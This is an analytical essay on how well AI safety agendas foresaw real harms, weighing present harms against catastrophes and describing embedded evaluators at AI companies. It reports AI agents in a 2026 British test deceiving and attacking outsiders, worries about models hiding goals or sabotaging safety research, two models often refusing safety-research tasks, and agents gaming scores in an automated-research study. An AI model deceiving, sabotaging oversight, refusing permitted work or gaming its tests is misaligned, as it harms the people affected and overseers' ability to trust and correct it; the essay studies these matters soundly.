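Critics of AI safety say the field overlooked ordinary people. The dispute became bitter in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training more powerful models for at least six months. Timnit Gebru and other AI ethicists replied that the letter focused on imaginary future minds and ignored how companies were already harming workers, artists and minorities.

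Raji and Dobbe (2024) develop this criticism in more detail in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*. For three of the five problems, they found a real failure that seemed to match, and they argue that the important causes in every case lay outside the software. The Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg looks like a failure of safe exploration, but crash investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". Managers could check whether safety drivers were paying attention but rarely did. At a Texas cancer centre that spent $62 million on IBM's Watson, privacy laws kept patients' records away from the system, so it based its advice on general guidelines, and doctors did not trust the advice enough to use it. Raji and Dobbe chose their cases to fit the problems, so the cases cannot show how often organisations are to blame. The British test still supports their argument, since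 the people who ran it had left internet access on and were not monitoring the agents as they worked. It also supports Amodei and colleagues, because a model that respected other people's interests would have needed less monitoring.

The complaint that AI agendas neglected present harms is fair about *Concrete Problems*, which explicitly left most of them to others, but much less fair about the agendas as a whole. The AAAI panel wanted attention to move from radical outcomes to short-term challenges, and most of the 84 guidelines covered fairness or privacy. A reader of all five agendas would not have anticipated sexual deepfakes and would have underestimated how much chatbots can harm their users, but would have been ready for most of the other harms up to 2026.

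Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, think the division between the two camps is a mistake. They propose to count any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI as AI safety, whether it concerns biased hiring or rogue agents. They argue that a field's boundaries affect who reads whom, who gets funding and whom politicians consult, so researchers should compare projects on their merits rather than by camp. A broader definition would have brought psychologists and safety researchers together, which might have helped with sycophancy. It wouldn't settle how to compare a small but certain harm with an enormous but uncertain one, which is much of what the camps disagree about.

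henryaj, who belongs to the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, raises a different objection. He argues that people who worried about AI helped to build what they feared. Two of the writers of *Concrete Problems*, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, helped develop the method of training models on human ratings as a way of making them safer. It also made chatbots useful enough to sell. Amodei then pushed for much larger models at OpenAI and went on to co-found Anthropic. henryaj admits that others might have done all this anyway. If they would not have, part of the harm in the table is a result of the safety agenda, which is a possibility that the five categories do not allow for. The same training method is also the probable source of much sycophancy.

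Defenders of the field reply that its main prediction is not yet due. Bostrom and others argued that people could lose control of systems much more capable than themselves, and on most tasks such systems do not exist yet. The absence of a catastrophe by 2026 therefore neither refutes the prediction nor proves the sceptics of 2009 right. The same people also predicted that AI systems would game their objectives, notice when they were being tested and deceive people in pursuit of a goal. These smaller predictions can be checked now, and they have proved largely accurate.

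How much the success of the smaller predictions should raise anyone's estimate of the larger danger depends on how likely they were to come true even if the argument for that danger was wrong. As an invented example, suppose someone gave the argument for loss of control a 10% chance of being right, and gave the smaller predictions a 90% chance of coming true if it was right and a 50% chance if it was wrong. Seeing the predictions come true would multiply the odds of 1 to 9 by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, giving odds of 1 to 5, a probability of about 17%. That is a real increase but far from proof. Someone who thought the predictions very unlikely to come true if the argument was wrong would have to raise their estimate much more.

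The Malicious Use report shows how much a prediction's date matters. Its five-year forecast period ended in February 2023, three months after the release of ChatGPT, when there was little sign of AI-run hacking and the report looked alarmist. Less than three years later, state-backed hackers were using AI to do most of their work. None of the five agendas gave a date for loss of control, so readers cannot tell from them how long to wait before calling that prediction unrealised.

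## What the record implies for choosing AI safety research

People can accept this history and still disagree about what AI safety researchers should work on. Some would shift effort to harms that are already happening, because forecasts of later ones have such a poor record. Others would keep working on catastrophes, because nobody gets a second attempt at preventing one. There is also a case for assuming that every list of harms is incomplete and funding general capacities that help even with unlisted ones, such as incident reporting, monitoring after release, outside evaluators and support for institutions as they adapt.

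### Present harms, catastrophes or general capacities

Researchers who work on a present harm, such as sexual deepfakes, can count victims and check whether a remedy reduces their number. But the history supports choosing present harms less than it seems to. In 2008 the American task force on child safety did a good study of what was already happening to teenagers online, yet it omitted sexual extortion and the effects of ordinary use on mood. The Asilomar organisers left out human genetic engineering partly because it was not imminent. Preferring present harms is itself a selection effect, since it keeps slow or later harms off the agenda. And by the time a harm is plain, businesses may depend on its cause, as advertisers had come to depend on third-party cookies.

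In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Seth Lazar calls the complaint that talk of future risks distracts from present ones "wrong on every level". He says that attention depends partly on political skill, and that only evidence can show whether one cause takes attention from another. The experiments with readers of AI news mostly support him. He also criticizes people who think only about extinction, because they offer no guidance for the likelier futures in which humanity survives but society changes irreversibly.

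The case for working to prevent catastrophes rests on the limits of learning from mistakes. Collingridge wanted people to prefer decisions they could reverse, but nobody can reverse an extinction. De Jong (2025) points out in *Ethics Readiness of Technology* that flexibility has limits even for lesser harms. In practice, flexibility often amounts to a periodic review. Her example is a large quantum computer that could break the encryption protecting today's communications. The ability to break codes is inherent in such a machine, so changing its design later would not fully remove the danger.

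Irreversibility is a good reason to take a harm seriously, but it doesn't show that the harm is likely or that research can prevent it. People could have made the same argument about grey goo. Garfinkel's point about hard-to-study risks also applies, because they tend to stay on lists of concerns whether or not they are real.

Vykhrest (2025), who worked on safety at TikTok, argues for general capacities in *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*. She says any technology will cause unintended harm at a large enough scale, so what matters is how quickly companies detect it and respond. She wants them to watch for new kinds of harm, prepare responses that include support for users as well as technical fixes, and warn one another. She notes that social media companies took years to set up a formal way of sharing information about terrorist material. She also wants mental health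 professionals on the teams that build AI companions. Her argument rests on professional experience, and she doesn't estimate how much harm such measures have prevented.

The record of general capacities is mixed. Ransomware payments fell after police disrupted two large gangs, and this didn't require anyone to have predicted ransomware in 1989. But reported losses from internet crime have grown more than a thousandfold in the quarter century that the FBI has been collecting reports. Detecting a harm is only useful if somebody has the power and a reason to respond. Activists in Myanmar warned Facebook, and OpenAI's testers expressed doubts about the flattering version of ChatGPT, but the people who could have acted gave these warnings too little weight.

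### A budget with invented numbers

Suppose a new AI product will cause a loss, but nobody knows what kind of harm will cause it. A funder can pay for targeted work on the harms on its list, which averts 30% of the loss if the actual harm is on the list and none of it otherwise. The same money spent on general capacities averts 15% of the loss whatever the harm is.

If there is a 60% chance that the harm is unlisted, targeted work averts 0.4 × 30 = 12 units on average, and general work averts 15. At 50%, targeted work averts 0.5 × 30 = 15 units, the same as general work.

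Suppose the list also includes a catastrophe that has a 1% chance of happening and would do 10,000 units of harm. Only targeted work reduces the expected harm, again by 30%. This adds 0.01 × 10,000 × 0.3 = 30 units to the value of targeted work, which rises to 42, while general work is still worth 15.

| Assumptions | Targeted work | General work |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harm, 60% chance that it is unlisted | 12 | 15 |
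| Ordinary harm, 50% chance that it is unlisted | 15 | 15 |
| 60% chance, plus the listed catastrophe | 42 | 15 |
| The same, but targeted work reduces the catastrophe by only 3% | 15 | 15 |
| The same, with the full 30%, but a 60% chance that the catastrophe has an unlisted cause | 24 | 15 |

The catastrophe dominates the calculation even though it will probably never happen. The two kinds of work would tie again only if its probability fell to 0.1%. The result depends just as much on whether the research works, as the row with a 3% reduction shows. The last row allows for a misplaced concern, like the one at Asilomar about antibiotic-resistant bacteria. Researchers who expect a catastrophe from one cause may do nothing to prevent one from another cause.

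Present harms are appealing targets because they can certainly go on the list. With the same numbers, targeted work on a present loss of 100 would be worth 30. But if companies now depend on the cause of the harm and will resist change, the work might avert only 10% of the loss and so be worth less than general work.

A real funder would rarely spend everything on one kind of work, because the best projects usually get money first and later ones achieve less. Suppose half the budget achieves four-fifths of what the whole would. With the catastrophe included, and ignoring any overlap, an even split would avert about 46 units (33.6 + 12), compared with 42 from spending everything on targeted work. If half the budget achieved only two-thirds as much as the whole, the split would avert 38, and spending everything on targeted work would be better.

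### Which of the numbers history can supply

History is most useful for estimating the chance that a harm is unlisted. Early agendas for several technologies omitted main harms, so the chance isn't close to zero. But people study those technologies partly because they were surprising, so nobody can use them to tell a 40% chance from a 60% one. The chance also depends on which lists the funder reads. The five early AI agendas together covered far more of the later harms than *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* did alone, so a funder can reduce the chance of missing a harm with little effort by reading rival lists.

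Some evidence suggests that targeted work varies widely in how much it achieves. Robot injuries in Ohio fell while safety engineers worked on the problem, although factory jobs fell too. The privacy harms that a government committee identified in 1973 grew after Congress adopted only part of the committee's remedy. There is too little evidence on general work to put a figure on how much it achieves.

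We can learn almost nothing from history about how likely a catastrophe is. Genetic engineering, the internet, robotics and social media have not caused one on the scale in the example, but this is only weak evidence that the risk is low. If each had carried a 1% chance, there would have been a 96% chance of seeing none, and even at 10% each, that chance would have been 66% (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). The record also could not include a technology that killed everybody, because nobody would be left to compare the lists.

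The choice between research on catastrophic risks and research on other harms therefore depends mostly on estimates that we can't get from history. Two people can agree about every case from Asilomar to MySpace and still reasonably fund different work if one thinks the risk of an AI catastrophe is 1% and the other thinks it is 0.01%.

### How far ahead it is worth looking

Lazar offers a way to decide when to anticipate harms early rather than wait for evidence. He thinks it is especially worthwhile when four conditions hold:

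- Technical progress is rapid.
- A discovery could spread through society soon after researchers make it.
- The possible outcomes range from very good to very bad.
- People have some means of influencing the outcome in advance.

Lazar thinks AI meets all of these conditions, but admits that people disagree about how quickly discoveries spread. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that research often takes a long time to become useful products. Lazar replies that companies can now send a new model to billions of people in a software update. OpenAI's flattering version of ChatGPT gives both sides some support, because it reached a huge number of users at once and the company could withdraw it within days.

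He thinks ethicists can influence AI more than nanotechnology, cloning or medicine, where in his view they can do little more than advise on whether to go ahead. This seems too pessimistic about the older fields. At Asilomar, for example, Sydney Brenner promoted the use of weakened bacteria, which built safety into the design.

Lazar also limits how far anticipation should reach, to the possible worlds that people can understand reasonably well from what they know now about AI and society. He calls this limit the "technological horizon." Within it, he asks which hazards and opportunities would arise if plausible extensions of today's systems gained some ability while institutions stayed much as they are, rather than trying to predict what will happen. For example, a few large platforms already have great power over their users, so AI agents that carry out long tasks for people would probably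 concentrate power further, though other forces could outweigh this tendency.

Some of the earlier omissions pass this test easily. In 2006 anyone could have predicted injuries in robotic warehouses from what was already known about the robots, the employers and repetitive strain. But ransomware and the sexual extortion of teenagers became widespread only after new ways of paying appeared. Lazar's method assumes that society stays fairly constant, so it will tend to miss harms that arise only when two separate innovations combine. Repeating the exercise whenever a related practice changes, such as how people pay or prove their identity, would catch some of these harms.

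The difficult case is what he calls transformative AI, which would rapidly change nearly every sector of society and have abilities that are hard to foresee in detail. He thinks it probably lies within the horizon. If it arrives in the next decade, he expects it to have an architecture similar to that of present systems, come from the same companies, and enter a world broadly like today's. Someone who rejects those assumptions should conclude that early ethical work on it is not worth doing.

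His assumption about the world is less secure than the others. Society might look familiar on the day such a system arrives but not five years later, and many of the harms would come during those years. For that period, he suggests looking for where existing ideas would fail. Political theories, for instance, usually assume that people have roughly equal abilities and depend on one another, which would not be true of software agents that can copy and merge themselves. This would help philosophers prepare, but it doesn't produce a forecast that anyone could check later.

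### A technology that may act against its overseers

A more basic objection is that AI is a poor match for the earlier technologies. People could usually learn about genetically engineered bacteria, browsers and warehouse robots by testing them, but an AI system might hide a dangerous goal during testing or sabotage the research meant to control it. If so, comparisons with those technologies could be badly misleading.

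The objection is right that the earlier cases provide no estimate of how often machines will deceive people, and that their relatively small disasters are no reason to expect small disasters from AI. The objection also weakens the case for general capacities, since monitoring works less well on a system that is trying to avoid it. In the invented budget, this is a reason to assume that only targeted work reduces the catastrophe.

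The history of ethics agendas is mainly about how people choose which harms to list, and people are still making that choice for AI. A committee of AI researchers can leave out problems that belong to another profession, just as a committee of molecular biologists can. Intelligent opponents are not entirely new, although with AI the opponent might be the product itself. Swindlers and ransomware gangs adapt to safeguards, and early agendas for the internet neglected them partly because the writers were thinking about colleagues rather than enemies.

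In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four advanced models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. They found no confirmed case of sabotage, although two Anthropic models often refused to help with safety research tasks. This is mildly reassuring about those models, but newer ones have since replaced them. The British test of July 2026 was less reassuring, because agents in that test deceived and attacked outsiders. Neither result shows what much more capable systems would do.

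### When AI can do the listed work

Choosing the right problem matters more if AI systems can solve the problems people choose. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents ten known failures to reduce, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, and use it to train a small model for about half an hour. A separate program scored the result on several public tests, and the agents could see one another's scores and build on them. The researchers kept one more test hidden to check that the methods had not merely taught the model to do well on the public tests.

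The agents' best methods improved on the untrained model in the hidden test for all ten failures. They also beat the ideas of 28 human researchers on all seven failures for which the researchers had proposed ideas, after about six hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers had up to eight hours to write an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' best method came from roughly 150 attempts. But an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150. Starting from a human idea did not improve the agents' results.

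Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 2.4% of the methods, mostly agents resubmitting the same method in the hope that it would score higher by chance. They also point out a more important limit, which is that no test exists for a failure that is new or was too rare to study in weaker models, so the agents have nothing to improve. They suggest training a model to predict the next generation's failures from those of earlier generations, which would amount to an automated ethics agenda, but nobody has yet shown that this works.

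A better list of harms becomes more valuable as people get better at fixing the problems on it. Suppose that, in the invented budget, AI doubles the share of a listed harm that targeted work averts, from 30% to 60%. Raising the chance that the harm is on the list by ten percentage points would then be worth 6 units instead of 3.

AI systems seem bad at deciding what belongs on a safety research agenda. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could judge proposals for AI safety research. A model wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored each one from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals in which one had scored at least two points higher and the researchers were strongly confident. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, picked the higher-scoring proposal 60% of the time, compared with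 an estimated 77% for human researchers. Guessing would give 50%, and with so few pairs each model's score is uncertain by about ten points, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from chance.

The human figures are not very impressive either. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with one another an estimated 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Discussion and strong confidence raised this to 68%, and it reached 77% only when Baig and colleagues kept just the pairs with a clear gap in scores. Some disagreements came from people misreading a proposal. One reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong doubted that either people or models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The study also measures only agreement, and experts can agree on the wrong priority. Still, a funder who relies on one reviewer's first impression should probably have less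 confidence in it, and asking reviewers to discuss their disagreements takes little effort.

Other studies suggest that the difficulty lies in choosing the problem rather than in research judgment generally. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, gave models and 24 human experts fixed research problems and measured how well they designed experiments. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing as the best expert to reach the same score. But when Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, asked eleven leading models to judge untested research ideas in management, the models barely beat chance. Models did better after training on journals' past decisions about what to publish. For an ethics agenda, this training carries a risk, because a model that learns from past decisions will also learn which subjects editors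 used to overlook.

### Questions to ask about a list

If neither experts nor models can reliably pick the best proposal, a funder can at least examine how people drew up the list of proposals, which requires no forecast. De Jong recommends something similar for early-stage technologies, whose effects are too uncertain to assess. She would study who is shaping expectations of the technology, and distinguish these "impact-makers" from the "impact-takers" who will live with the results but have little say. Each selection effect from the earlier technologies suggests a question to ask about the list.

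| Selection effect | Question to ask | An omission it might have caught |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders set the scope | Who decided what to leave out, and who is now responsible for it? | Military uses of recombinant DNA |
| People inherit categories | Where did the headings come from, and what was their original purpose? | Online fraud |
| Public alarm | Which harms have no obvious culprit? | Unhappiness among teenage social media users |
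| Professional incentives | Who studies this kind of harm, and why are they absent? | Repetitive strain in robotic warehouses |
| Preference for measurable harms | What would nobody notice, because nobody counts it? | Patients who put too much weight on a treated knee |

The ten failures in the automated research study are a good test case for these questions because Chen and colleagues explain how they chose them. They wanted failures that researchers had already studied widely and could measure with public tests. That was sensible for their experiment, but it limits the list to the field's existing categories and leaves out whatever is hard to score. The list includes sycophancy, which covers part of what happens when a chatbot encourages a delusion. It omits a lonely person's growing dependence on a chatbot, which a psychiatrist might have asked them to include.

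In 98% of their attempts to reduce sycophancy, the agents used variations on a single approach from the existing literature. Automated research could therefore reinforce a field's habits unless people deliberately give the agents unfamiliar problems.

Asking these questions will not make a list complete. The group that met at Asilomar in 2025 was varied, but it still hardly discussed gain-of-function research. The questions can also lead to endless additions, because there is always another profession that was not represented. A funder could limit this by requiring anyone who proposes an addition to name a specific harm, the people it would affect and an observation that would show it had begun.

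### Evaluators inside the companies

In late 2026 AI companies began to pay more attention to outside evaluation, a general capacity. Evaluators had usually tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this misses important risks. A company may use a dangerous model internally long before selling it, and safety also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which an outsider with access only to the model can't see. Apollo, which tests models for deception, says testing finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development.

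Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment and workspace. A month later, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as OpenAI's assessors. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI examining whether models try to undermine their own safety controls. Transluce staff will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

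These arrangements give evaluators more freedom than before. When METR (2026) assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto or redact it, although Anthropic did neither. Under the new arrangements, Anthropic can still redact confidential information, but METR may disclose that material was redacted and whether it mattered to the findings. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of Apollo's work at OpenAI.

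These terms soon had their first major test in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. That is a legitimate safety concern as well as a commercial one, but the redactions leave readers to trust METR's judgment on the most important points.

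Members of Parliament have the same difficulty. Byrne (2026), who chairs the House of Commons committee responsible for business and science, asked Anthropic for the full report, but the company declined because of the commercially sensitive material. In a letter of 4 December he asked again, for a confidential copy, arguing that a reason not to publish something doesn't justify withholding it from a committee that scrutinises AI. He gave the company until 11 December.

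Critics doubt that evaluators can do much under such conditions. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff, is too close to the company socially, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't withdraw. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors but says the pilot falls short of Sam Altman's September promise of employee-level access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the arrangement "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings when making decisions.

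Outside evaluators count as a general capacity only if they are free to notice things nobody asked them to look for. Apollo's and Transluce's assignments at OpenAI cover subversion, deception, manipulation and reward hacking, all already on safety researchers' lists. Those are reasonable priorities for small teams with a few weeks or months. But if an evaluator saw signs that ordinary users were becoming dependent on a chatbot, that would fall outside the assignment, and the evaluator might need the company's agreement to pursue it.
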